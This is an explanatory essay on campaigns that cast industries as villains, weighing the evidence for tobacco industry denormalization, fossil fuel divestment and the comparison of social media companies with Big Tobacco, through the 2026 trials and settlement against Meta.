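The tobacco-control researchers Malone, Grundy and Bero reviewed the studies of industry denormalization published through 2010. They found 60 articles reporting 56 studies, 46 of them American. They concluded that robust evidence supports the strategy, with most studies linking it to less smoking, fewer people starting and more smokers intending to quit. But 37 of the 56 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they surveyed people once or surveyed different people each time. Such studies can show that people who distrust the industry smoke less,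 but they cannot establish why. Only four studies followed the same people over time, and only four were randomized trials.

Randomized trials are the best test of cause, and they mostly did not support the strategy. In three of them, researchers showed school students antismoking advertisements with different themes. Advertisements about industry manipulation did not reduce the students' intention to smoke. In one trial, with high school students in Virginia, advertisements about the hardships in smokers' lives did reduce it.

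The reviewers offered several explanations. A few viewings in a classroom may be too weak a dose compared with years of television. This explanation is reasonable, and researchers could test it by showing the advertisements more often. In the Virginia trial, the advertisements that worked were the only ones that students remembered having seen before. Participants may also have misunderstood the message, since only 34 percent in that trial correctly identified the industry theme. Misunderstanding explains less, though, because in the two larger trials most students who remembered the advertisements had understood them. Finally, the strategy may work on whole populations rather than on individuals, but almost any failed experiment could be explained that way.

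Campaigns that did not blame the industry have also done well. Minnesota's campaign, which began in the mid-1980s, dealt with health, cost, social isolation and self-image. From 1986 to 1989 the adult smoking rate there fell by 16.3 percent, about twice the national decline of 8.7 percent. The Food and Drug Administration's national campaign "The Real Cost", which began in 2014, mainly showed teenagers what smoking does to the body and how addiction takes away control. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) followed 5,185 young people and found lower odds of starting to smoke where the campaign was more intense.

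Tobacco companies seem to have fought anything that threatened sales. The Tobacco Institute called Minnesota's plan "a revolutionary attack on our industry", even though the plan did not portray the companies as villains. The companies' furious reaction to industry denormalization therefore may not show that it works, although supporters sometimes cite it as evidence.

Philip Morris's own campaign against youth smoking, "Think. Don't Smoke", is a less useful comparison because the company had little reason to make it effective. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, found that young people who remembered the "truth" campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to say they would smoke soon, though no more likely to start. But teenagers who already dislike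 smoking may be more likely to remember "truth".

The evidence that "truth" reduced youth smoking is therefore better than the evidence that its accusation was the reason.

### Distrust of the industry and quitting

In many surveys, smokers who think badly of tobacco companies are more likely to say they want to quit. Pamela Ling, the lead researcher on a survey of young adults, said she saw "a huge effect" of attitudes toward the industry (UCSF, 2009). Surveys like this cannot show whether the attitude or the wish to quit came first. People who have decided to quit may come to resent the companies, and people who enjoy smoking have a reason to think better of them.

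Researchers surveyed smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, then interviewed them again. Smokers with stronger beliefs against the industry were more likely to intend to quit, but their initial beliefs did not predict whether they had quit by the second interview. Those whose beliefs had hardened between the interviews were more likely to have quit. Their growing anger may have led them to quit, or it may have followed quitting.

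The court that found the companies guilty of deception also made them pay for advertisements setting out the facts. Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*, found that smokers who had seen the advertisements were more likely to intend to quit, but no more likely to have tried. Fewer than half of American adults remembered seeing them.

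Some of the standard survey questions are also out of date. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages*, a 2024 study of lesbian, bisexual and other sexual minority women, found that anti-industry beliefs helped explain why antismoking messages made participants more willing to quit. One of its four test statements was that cigarette companies deny that cigarettes cause cancer. The big American companies now admit this on their websites. Someone who agrees with the statement may dislike the companies without knowing what they now say.

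### Harm reduction and vaping

Harm reduction is a different remedy, in which smokers who cannot or will not give up nicotine get it from a less harmful product, such as an e-cigarette. Nicotine keeps people smoking, but the smoke does most of the damage. In randomized trials, more smokers have quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with patches or gum. This approach doesn't require casting tobacco companies as villains, and it may even give them a useful role, since several of them sell e-cigarettes.

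That is hard to accept for anyone who believes the companies habitually lie. They once sold "light" cigarettes to worried smokers as a safer choice, though they were no safer. In a Truth Initiative survey of 1,200 Americans, 59 percent did not believe that the industry was trying to help reduce the health effects of smoking, and 77 percent had an unfavorable view of the e-cigarette industry. Companies also have a commercial reason to be known for something other than cigarettes, since selling vapes might soften disapproval of them, as other lines of business did for Vergne's arms makers.

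The other worry is that vaping makes smoking look normal again. *Adolescents' perceptions of tobacco accessibility and smoking norms and attitudes*, a Scottish study, found that teenagers who vaped had more positive attitudes toward smoking and thought tobacco was easier to get. The researchers suspected that e-cigarettes had slowed the denormalization of smoking, but they could not rule out that teenagers drawn to one product are also drawn to the other.

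The two approaches conflict less if campaigners separate a company's record from the properties of its products. A tobacco company's past lies are a good reason to ignore its claims about vaping and rely on independent trials, but they are not evidence that vaping is as bad as smoking. Smokers who have learned to distrust everything the industry sells may miss this distinction and keep smoking, though it is unclear how many do.

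Blaming tobacco companies was meant to spare smokers. "We've always demonized the industry and not the smoker," a representative of California's program told CancerNetwork. But governments have usually attacked the industry and the habit together, with smoking bans and warning pictures, and smokers have suffered as a result. According to *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation*, smoking in Scotland is now concentrated in the poorest areas, and the people there bear most of the stigma. *Tobacco in Australia* reports that smokers who feel stigmatized are less likely to tell doctors and nurses that they smoke.

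### The industry's standing today

In December 2024, YouGov's *Industry Evaluations* (2024) asked American adults to rate 23 industries. Tobacco had the worst result, slightly behind gambling, and 58 percent gave it the most negative of the four possible ratings. Here is how it compared with some other industries that campaigners have accused:

| Industry | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Not sure |
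| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobacco | 15% | 77% | 8% |
| Social media | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Oil and gas | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 37% | 49% | 15% |

The public's hostility extends to newer nicotine products. In March 2026, 58 percent of American adults wanted to ban e-cigarette advertisements from television and streaming services, according to Verasight's *E-cigarettes top the list of products Americans would ban from TV ads* (2026). Only 31 percent wanted to ban alcohol advertisements.

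A single brand can still regain some trust. Marketing Brew's *Dawn is the most trusted brand in America for the second year* (2026) reported that Marlboro was one of the two brands that gained the most trust in a 2026 survey by the polling company Morning Consult. A brand can gain a lot of trust and still have little, so this does not contradict YouGov's result.

The tobacco industry's bad reputation has not protected the programs that helped create it. In 2025 the federal government removed many of the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco regulators, including most of the senior leaders. It also ended "Tips from Former Smokers", a campaign that the American Lung Association's *Key Findings* credits with helping more than a million people quit.

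## Fossil fuel companies as a rogue industry

The evidence against tobacco companies came largely from their internal documents. In 2012 the American writer and activist Bill McKibben made a case against coal, oil and gas companies that relied on arithmetic rather than leaks or lawsuits. He argued that the industry owned far more fuel than the world could safely burn and planned to sell it anyway. His organization, 350.org, then urged universities, churches and pension funds to divest, or sell their investments in the industry. The campaign aimed mainly at the industry's reputation, because other investors can easily buy any shares these institutions sell.

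### McKibben's three numbers

McKibben made the argument in *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* (2012), an article for Rolling Stone. According to Common Dreams (2012), it had about 112,000 Facebook likes after two months. The three numbers were these:

- 2°C. Governments had recognized this limit on global warming in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. By 2012, 167 countries had endorsed it, including oil exporters such as the United Arab Emirates. Many scientists thought the limit too high.
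- 565 gigatons (billion tons). Scientists estimated that humanity could emit about this much more carbon dioxide by midcentury and still have a four-in-five chance of staying below 2°C. The world emitted 31.6 gigatons in 2011. At that rate the allowance would last about 18 years.
- 2,795 gigatons. Burning all the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release this much. The figure came from the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a group of London financial analysts and environmentalists who wanted to warn investors.

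Burning all the reserves would release about five times as much carbon dioxide as the 2°C limit allows, so 80 percent of them would have to stay in the ground. But companies had already borrowed money against those reserves, and their share prices depended on them. McKibben put the loss from leaving that 80 percent unburned at about $20 trillion.

McKibben called fossil fuel companies "a rogue industry", arguing that their business plan is itself the offense. A clothing company can close its sweatshops and go on selling clothes, but an oil company that carries out its plan helps to wreck the climate even if it breaks no law and tells no lies. The argument applies to every company with large reserves, so it doesn't put the blame on a few bad ones.

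McKibben also had practical reasons for wanting an enemy. Environmentalists had spent years asking people to change their light bulbs and politicians to act, but emissions had kept rising. He wrote that "movements require enemies", and climate change had lacked one.

McKibben's figures are better evidence about the fuel than about who is to blame. The 2,795 gigatons include the reserves of countries such as Venezuela and Kuwait, which have no shares for a university to sell. By his figures, the reserves of ExxonMobil, BP, Gazprom, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell would together use up just over a quarter of the 565 gigatons, but they make up only about 5 percent of the 2,795. McKibben acknowledged that campaigners would still need a strategy for the governments. Reserves heat the planet only when somebody buys the fuel and burns it, so customers contribute to the warming too.

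### Borrowing from apartheid and tobacco

Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania started a divestment campaign in 2011, and McKibben made it international. Its model was the 1980s campaign against companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. By McKibben's count, 155 campuses eventually divested in that earlier campaign.

The political scientist David Victor has called fossil fuel divestment "a symbolic sideshow" because it will not deprive the companies of capital. A defender replied in Boston Review's *Get Carbon Off Campus* that Victor misunderstands the purpose of divestment, which is to make institutions judge the industry morally and answer for their judgment.

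Ferns and colleagues studied how campaigners tried to produce such judgments. They collected 342 texts by activists, most of them from 350.org, McKibben and related projects, along with 648 news articles from June 2012 to December 2017 and 231 texts by politicians, financiers, celebrities and institutions that had divested. They also interviewed 13 people, eight of them activists. They then sorted the activists' arguments by theme. Activists described the industry in terms of "death", "disease" and "deception", and themselves in terms of "justice", "morality" and "political struggle". The activists' most common historical comparisons by far were to apartheid and tobacco. They used apartheid almost only when talking about their own side, and tobacco almost only when talking about the industry.

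Ferns and colleagues call the apartheid comparison a deep analogy because it rests on the relations between the people involved, even though an oil company does not look much like a racist government. In both cases, outsiders refuse to profit from an injustice that falls mostly on others. The analogy also carries over the anger, sympathy and pride that people attach to the older struggle. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, a leader of that struggle, lent the comparison his authority in 2014 when he called for "an apartheid-style boycott to save the planet". The analogy let students arguing about their college's investments present themselves as the successors of people whom almost everyone now admires.

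The comparison between fossil fuel and tobacco companies is a surface analogy, because the two look alike. Both sell a harmful product, and people need no special knowledge to see the similarity. A student at Warwick University said that the campaigns against smoking "have done the work for us". Activists circulated a picture of the cartoon Joe Camel as the head of a fossil fuel company. A spokesman for 350.org said that Americans saw cigarette makers as "merchants of death" and that he wanted them to see fossil fuel companies the same way.

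The activists deliberately accused the whole industry. A student in Edinburgh explained that they avoided singling out BP or Exxon, or even oil, because the phrase "the fossil fuel industry" set all the companies apart as "the bad boys in the school yard". They also denied that the companies could reform. The Warwick student compared a cleaner fossil fuel company to a healthier cigarette. In 2012, by contrast, McKibben had hoped that pressure might turn the oil giants into "true energy companies".

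According to Ferns, the campaign needed both analogies. "You cannot, as a movement, only shame big companies", he told Stanford Social Innovation Review. University boards can be conservative, and the comparison with apartheid helped convince them that the campaigners were moral people.

The people and institutions that repeated an analogy often had a history with its subject. The British Medical Association, which voted to divest in 2014, compared fossil fuels to tobacco. Churches that already refused to invest in tobacco and weapons added fossil fuels to the list. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, remembered opposing apartheid as a student. Institutions less involved in the divestment movement tended to divest without using the analogies. Oslo, for example, gave environmental reasons for selling its coal investments in 2015.

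This is good evidence of how activists tried to stigmatize the industry and who joined them. It is weaker evidence that the analogies changed anyone's mind, since doctors and churches may have divested for other reasons and found the comparison useful afterwards. The tobacco analogy also obscures the large difference that most people could do without cigarettes tomorrow, but not without heating or transport. Ferns and colleagues found that activists passed over this difference. The researchers are hardly neutral, since they end by hoping that their findings will help such campaigns.

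### Whether a radical demand helped moderate ones

In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines used the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's radicals affect its moderates. The effect can be negative, when the public judges the moderates by the radicals' behavior, or positive, when the moderates look reasonable by comparison. Haines studied the civil rights movement, in which Malcolm X made Martin Luther King Jr. seem less extreme to white Americans.

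Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who study business and the environment, looked for the same effect in the American climate debate. They write in The Conversation that earlier campaigners had asked for limits on carbon without demonizing an industry, while McKibben called the fossil fuel industry a public enemy. They used software to analyze about 42,000 articles on climate change from 300 newspapers, published from 2011 to 2015. The software mapped the links between people, organizations and issues, and scored how central each was to the coverage.

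Before the second half of 2012, McKibben, 350.org and divestment were at the margins of the climate change debate. By 2013 they had moved to the center, along with moderate ideas that the researchers classed as liberal. *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* (Guest, 2017) reports that the scores of these liberal issues rose by 97 percent on average, and that of a carbon tax by 134 percent. The scores of both groups fell in late 2014 and early 2015 but stayed above their earlier level.

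Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything* (2014), which blamed capitalism as a whole, had far less influence on the coverage. Schifeling and Hoffman think this is because business people could translate McKibben's demand into their own language. "Keep it in the ground" became a warning about "stranded assets", meaning reserves that might lose their value, and even the governor of the Bank of England took it up. Roberts (2017), in *The McKibben effect*, concludes that radicals should look for ideas that others can spread without them. But the idea of stranded assets had started in finance. McKibben took his third number from analysts who were already writing for investors and might have reached the Bank of England without him.

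Other events could also explain part of the shift. Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, and severe weather was one of the issues that moved toward the center. President Obama announced plans to limit emissions from power plants in June 2013. The researchers had no similar country without a divestment campaign to compare with the United States. Their scores also measure attention rather than support, and a newspaper can give a carbon tax attention by attacking it. Roberts adds that the American debate is unusual because one of the two main parties rejected climate policy altogether.

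In 2021, researchers tested whether divestment changes public opinion in four survey experiments with almost 4,000 people in the United States, India and South Africa. In the first three, participants read an invented news article in which 1,000 organizations considering divestment either went ahead or did not. In the fourth, some participants watched a video made by 350.org. News of divestment persuaded people that it was becoming more common. But it had almost no effect on their opinion of fossil fuel companies or their support for climate policies, even when the article described the divestors as varied and the cost to them as high.

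One article or video is limited exposure, and most people had made up their minds about climate change long before 2021. A years-long campaign might do more, for instance by recruiting new activists. But the experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that people think less of an industry once they learn that respected institutions have cut ties with it.

### "Exxon knew"

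McKibben's 2012 argument did not depend on anyone having lied. Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, had just told a New York audience that global warming was real and called it an "engineering problem". McKibben thought this made Tillerson reckless, since someone who accepts the science has less excuse for spending $100 million a day looking for more oil and gas.

In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accused ExxonMobil of paying for climate denial and copying the tobacco industry's methods. In their book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced some of the same scientists through the controversies over tobacco and climate change. In 2015, reporters at InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times published accounts of Exxon's own research. Its scientists had studied the warming effect of carbon dioxide since the late 1970s,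 and many of their projections turned out to be accurate. But in later decades the company told the public that the science was highly uncertain. Campaigners summed this up as "Exxon knew".

The charge gave some institutions a reason to act that they had not found in the arithmetic. In March 2016 a charity of the Rockefeller family, whose fortune came from Exxon's predecessor Standard Oil, announced that it would divest. It accused ExxonMobil of "morally reprehensible conduct", as quoted by Ferns and colleagues. The charity said the company had apparently confused the public about climate change while spending millions to protect its own facilities from the effects.

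Exxon's records are much better evidence of what a company knew than anything the Nye Committee found about arms makers and the First World War. They are less damaging than the tobacco documents in one way, because the basic science was public. McKibben himself published a popular book about global warming in 1989. A driver in the 1990s could have read about the danger in a library, though advertisements calling the science unsettled made it easier to ignore. The more serious accusation is that the company helped delay laws that would have cut emissions. To prove that, accusers would have to show what Congress would have done without the company's efforts. Nye had a similar difficulty with the decision to go to war in 1917.

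A US court ruled in 2006 that tobacco companies had deceived the public, but the courts have not settled that question for fossil fuel companies. In 2019 a New York judge cleared Exxon of misleading its investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate rules. The judge did not decide whether Exxon had deceived the public about the science, as many American states and cities have alleged in other lawsuits.

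"Exxon knew" also names a single company, which the Edinburgh student had wanted to avoid. A coal company that never studied the climate could say the accusation has nothing to do with it, but McKibben's three numbers still apply to that company.

### The objection that customers feel accused

In *Why demonising support for fossil fuels could backfire on campaigners* (2015), Adam Corner warned that if campaigners describe support for fossil fuels as immoral or evil, people who depend on these fuels may feel closer to the companies than to the campaigners. Corner worked at Climate Outreach, a British organization that studies how to talk to the public about climate change. He admired the divestment campaign for giving activists achievable victories. But its story relies on a villain from whom good people can separate themselves, which is difficult when almost everyone pays an energy bill.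 Corner considered these customers complicit but not hypocritical, because most have no alternative.

He also doubted the comparison with South Africa. Most people already agreed that racism was wrong when that divestment campaign took off, so the campaign only had to express that belief. No such agreement existed about fossil fuels in 2015.

Corner based the warning on Climate Outreach's research with groups of young people and its work for a coalition of climate charities. These people tended to react against a simple division into "us" and "them", but he gave no figures, and such groups are too small to show how common the reaction is. *The Radical Flank*, an experimental study by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, gives some indirect support. People read about protest movements that were peaceful, violent or mixed, including an American movement against fracking. Support for the activists depended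 on whether readers identified with them. However, the study compared violence with nonviolence, while Corner was worried about blame.

In 2012, McKibben wrote that because everyone benefits from cheap fuel, fighting climate change had been "like trying to build a movement against yourself". His solution was to name an enemy. An Edinburgh activist told Ferns and colleagues in 2013 that people who blame themselves will think about driving less and recycling more, but will not "put up a fight". McKibben also denied that customers and companies were equally responsible. He argued that the industry had used its money to block laws that would have given people other choices, and so was partly to blame for their dependence on fossil fuels. The Tyee (2013) reported that he was not worried about "too much polarization", because he thought only a louder movement could match the companies' influence.

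This is a good answer to the question of who is responsible, but people who have just filled their tank may not hear it that way. The 2021 experiments found no sign of a large backlash, but participants were only told about divestment, not accused of anything.

A British message test from 2025 suggests that campaigners can effectively cast the industry as a villain when they ask nothing of the audience. The think tank Persuasion UK tested five messages against the right-wing party Reform UK on 6,000 adults. According to DeSmog's *Exposing Reform's Oil Ties Significantly Reduces Party Support, New Research Finds* (2025), the message about the party's fossil fuel donors hurt it most, more than one about its denial of climate facts. But voters can resent a party's donors without thinking about their own gas boilers. A carbon tax would be a harder test, because customers would notice it in their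 bills. Partly for that reason, McKibben's version would have shared out the proceeds in equal monthly checks.

The companies appeal to the same dependence when they stress the world's need for energy or the customer's own carbon footprint. There is little research on how well this works. A review by the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication found only 64 studies, published between 1988 and 2025, on how the industry talks about climate change or how the public responds.

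### Opinion, investment and policy by 2026

In YouGov's December 2024 survey, most American adults rated the oil and gas industry negatively, but far more rated tobacco negatively. Twelve years after McKibben's article, the oil and gas industry had a poor reputation but was not an outcast. The survey cannot show how much of the dislike came from the campaign, since people also resent oil companies for high gasoline prices and spills.

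Some of the campaign's natural allies have gone quiet. McKibben has complained of "climate hushing" among Democrats and blames consultants who read the polls, according to MasterResource, a free-market blog unsympathetic to his cause. *How Bill McKibben Lost the Plot*, also by a critic and published in The New Atlantis, says his latest book reads "like the end of an era".

Divestment pledges grew quickly. Roberts counted 749 institutions with $5.53 trillion in 2017, and by the early 2020s more than 1,500 institutions with about $40 trillion had made pledges. These sums are roughly the institutions' total assets, most of which were never in fossil fuels, although the trade publication Trellis wrote that almost $41 trillion "has been divested". The institutions sold far less than that. Corner cited an estimate of $50 billion in early 2015.

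In 2020 Shell warned shareholders that divestment could lower its share price, and Exxon told regulators that divestment could raise the cost of capital. Companies have legal reasons to list even unlikely risks, so these warnings do not show that the harm occurred. A comparison of more than 30 countries linked divestment to less finance for domestic oil and gas companies. Yet total finance for the industry rose, and banks in countries with strong divestment movements provided more money to companies abroad. Mark van Baal of the shareholder group Follow This told Gas Outlook that any effect on share prices is temporary and that the shares end up with less responsible owners.

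In 2025 BP cut its planned spending on renewable energy and raised its spending on oil and gas. McKibben's 2012 article described a similar retreat in December 2011, when BP closed its solar division about a decade after adopting the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". One explanation for the 2025 change is McKibben's, that oil is more profitable. Another is that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices and made governments worry more about supply than about emissions.

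American policy never followed the villain frame very closely. Congress did not pass a carbon tax. Its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, mostly paid people and companies to adopt cleaner energy, an approach that doesn't depend on blaming the industry. In 2025 President Trump ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement for a second time, and Congress ended many of the 2022 law's subsidies early. It is hard to attribute either the original law or these reversals to the campaign against fossil fuel companies, because other issues largely decided the elections that led to them.

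Even the industry's losses are doubtful evidence of stigma. Ferns and colleagues treat the coal company Peabody Energy's 2016 bankruptcy as a sign that the stigma had taken hold. But Peabody had borrowed heavily to expand, and American power plants were switching from coal to cheap natural gas, another fossil fuel. Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025) note that the world's fossil fuel use and emissions were still rising.

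## Social media's comparison with Big Tobacco

In October 2021 American senators began comparing Facebook to the tobacco industry, after a former employee leaked the company's research on its young users. Facebook, which also owns Instagram, changed its name to Meta later that month. By the end of 2026 Meta had lost two jury trials over harm to young people and had agreed to pay American states at least $12 billion. Its business had also grown much bigger since 2021, and Congress still had not passed the main law Meta's critics wanted.

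### Frances Haugen's disclosures

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The newspaper began publishing its stories in September 2021, and Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on October 5. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that "Facebook and big tech are facing their big tobacco moment" (Engadget, *Facebook whistleblower hearing*). *Whistle-blower to US Senate* (Levine and Rafford, 2021) reports that lawmakers of both parties made the same comparison. Haugen wanted the government to regulate Facebook as it regulates tobacco, cars and opioids.

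The comparison was closest on internal research. Haugen accused Facebook of repeatedly misleading the public about what its studies had found on children's safety, much as tobacco companies had hidden their own findings. According to the most quoted slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, but this figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that the research had covered 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and that on 11 of them more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The surveys recorded what girls believed about Instagram, which is weaker evidence than the tobacco companies had about cigarettes.

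A court filing unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 study by Facebook, now Meta, in which people who stopped using its products for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, the company ended the project, and one employee worried that keeping bad results private would look like what the tobacco companies had done. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, and participants' answers may indeed have been influenced by an expectation that a break would make them feel better.

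The other similarities were young customers and a product that is hard to stop using. Haugen said that Facebook wanted to grow "by hooking kids", according to The Washington Times (2021). Critics pointed to endless feeds, videos that play automatically and notifications that prompt users to return. These features encourage people to stay longer, but nicotine is a drug, and psychiatrists have not agreed that heavy use of social media is an addiction.

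Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied that a company wanting to ignore such research would not have built a large program to do it. Tobacco companies also employed many scientists, so this proves little. But Haugen's leak gave companies a reason to study harm less. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told the Senate that after her disclosures, company lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

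### Federal bills

Two days after the hearing, Gordon (2021) warned in *Big Tobacco wars hint at how long Congress could take* that a crackdown might be slow. Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 2009, 15 years after the tobacco executives testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The main proposal since Haugen's testimony has been the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). It would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package, without the duty of care, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called that version "dead in the Senate". In August a Senate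 committee unanimously approved KOSA again.

Senator Rand Paul then blocked an attempt to pass KOSA without a recorded vote. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) describes the duty of care as a red line for members of both chambers. It also covers a proposed ban on accounts for children under 16, which a House committee had weakened to a rule about parental consent.

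Supporters also tried to attach a narrower bill to the annual defense act. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly promoted the abuse or hosted images of it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that companies would weaken encryption to avoid lawsuits. The House version of the defense act omits the bill, and as of December 5, 2026, the two chambers had not published their compromise, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026).

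Congress has passed one relevant law since 2021, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The law does not regulate the design features that critics compared to nicotine.

### State laws and Australia's age limit

The states moved faster than Congress, but NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued about a dozen of them, arguing that their laws violated the constitutional right to free speech. In the spring of 2025, federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for minors' accounts.

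Higher courts ruled more favorably for the states later that year. In August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law while a lawsuit against it continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In September an appeals court upheld most of a California law against addictive feeds for minors. In November another appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14.

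Some states copied tobacco policy directly by requiring warning labels on social media. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for a label in 2024, and Minnesota and California passed their laws in 2025.

Australia went furthest. Since December 10, 2025, platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The law puts the responsibility entirely on the companies, with no penalties for children or parents. Within about five weeks, the platforms had closed or restricted some 4.7 million accounts, by the government's count. That is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, influenced the law more than Haugen did. The wife of South Australia's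 premier read it and urged her husband to act, and his state's plan led to the national one.

### The trials of 2026

Section 230 of a 1996 law protects American platforms from liability for what users post. To get around it, plaintiffs sued over the platforms' design. They argued that endless feeds and autoplay are the companies' own work, whatever the videos contain. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the defendants objected repeatedly during the Los Angeles trial that the questions were getting into content.

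The main American cases of the year went like this:

| Case | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| New Mexico against Meta, on children's safety (March) | The jury set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. |
| A 20-year-old woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles (March) | The jury awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July. YouTube said it would too. |
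| 29 states against Meta, Oakland (August) | Meta settled in the second week of the trial. |
| New Mexico trial over Meta's statements on privacy, hate speech and misinformation (September) | The jury found that Meta had lied willfully 26 times. |
| Two plaintiffs against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles (October) | Jury selection began on October 28. |

The Los Angeles plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., blamed a childhood addiction to social media for worsening her psychological problems. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The $6 million award is trivial for these companies, but thousands of similar lawsuits were pending. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said that big tech's "free rein to addict and harm children is over".

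The Oakland case resembled the tobacco lawsuits more closely, because the plaintiffs were states and their claims included deception. Their lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children.

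Meta settled on August 26, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The deal covers 47 states, and the federal judge approved it the same day for the 29 in the Oakland case. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the required changes, including a cap on children's daily use, a block on overnight use that only parents can lift, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on visible "like" counts.

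Meta must pay another $5 billion only if competitors such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms. This is an unusual way to turn a case against one company into rules for an industry. Meta has some reason to want its competitors to sign, even at that price, because otherwise teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok.

Georgia's attorney general called Meta's $17.1 billion settlement the largest state consumer protection settlement in history outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. The main tobacco settlement was far larger, with cigarette companies agreeing to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called Meta's offer a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). Spread over ten years, even the full $17.1 billion averages less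 than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue a year. If the limits on children's use work, they could cost the company more in the long run, because fewer children might grow up to be adult users.

### What changed for the companies

Meta's revenue rose from $118 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2025, and the number of people using at least one of its apps each day grew from about 2.8 billion to more than 3.5 billion. Revenue dipped slightly in 2022, a drop usually explained by Apple's new privacy rules and competition from TikTok. Instagram use among American teenagers barely changed, from 62 percent in 2022 to 61 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

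The share of American teenagers who told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in late 2024. Only 14 percent said that it had a mostly negative effect on themselves. People who think a product harms others but not them have little reason to give it up, though they may well support rules for it. Adults are also critical of social media, but in YouGov's December 2024 survey far fewer of them rated it negatively than rated tobacco negatively.

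### The dispute over evidence of harm

Smoking makes lung cancer roughly ten times as likely or more. Nobody has found an effect close to that size for social media, and researchers disagree about whether it has much effect on teenagers' mental health.

Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in depression among teenagers, especially girls, since the early 2010s. In *The Anxious Generation* he argues that the rise began when teenagers moved their social lives onto phones, and that it happened in several countries at once. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed the book in Nature in 2024, wrote that hundreds of studies had found no effects, small effects or mixed effects. She added that studies following young people over time suggested that those who already had problems used social media more. She suggested other causes, including economic hardship, the opioid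 epidemic and exposure to violence.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that this figure mixes boys with girls and social media with television. Haidt prefers to compare girls who use social media for many hours a day with girls who don't use it, which shows a much larger gap in depression. But Odgers's point applies to that comparison, since depressed girls may spend more time online because they are depressed.

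In 2018 economists paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved slightly. Haidt argues that such studies miss the main damage, because one person who quits still lives among people who are always on their phones. The best evidence for his view comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one college after another. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived at their college. The effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. The order in which colleges got access had little to do with their students' mood, so this is fairly good evidence that Facebook caused the decline. However, the study covers college students using a website in the mid-2000s, and its results may not apply to 13-year-olds with video feeds on their phones.

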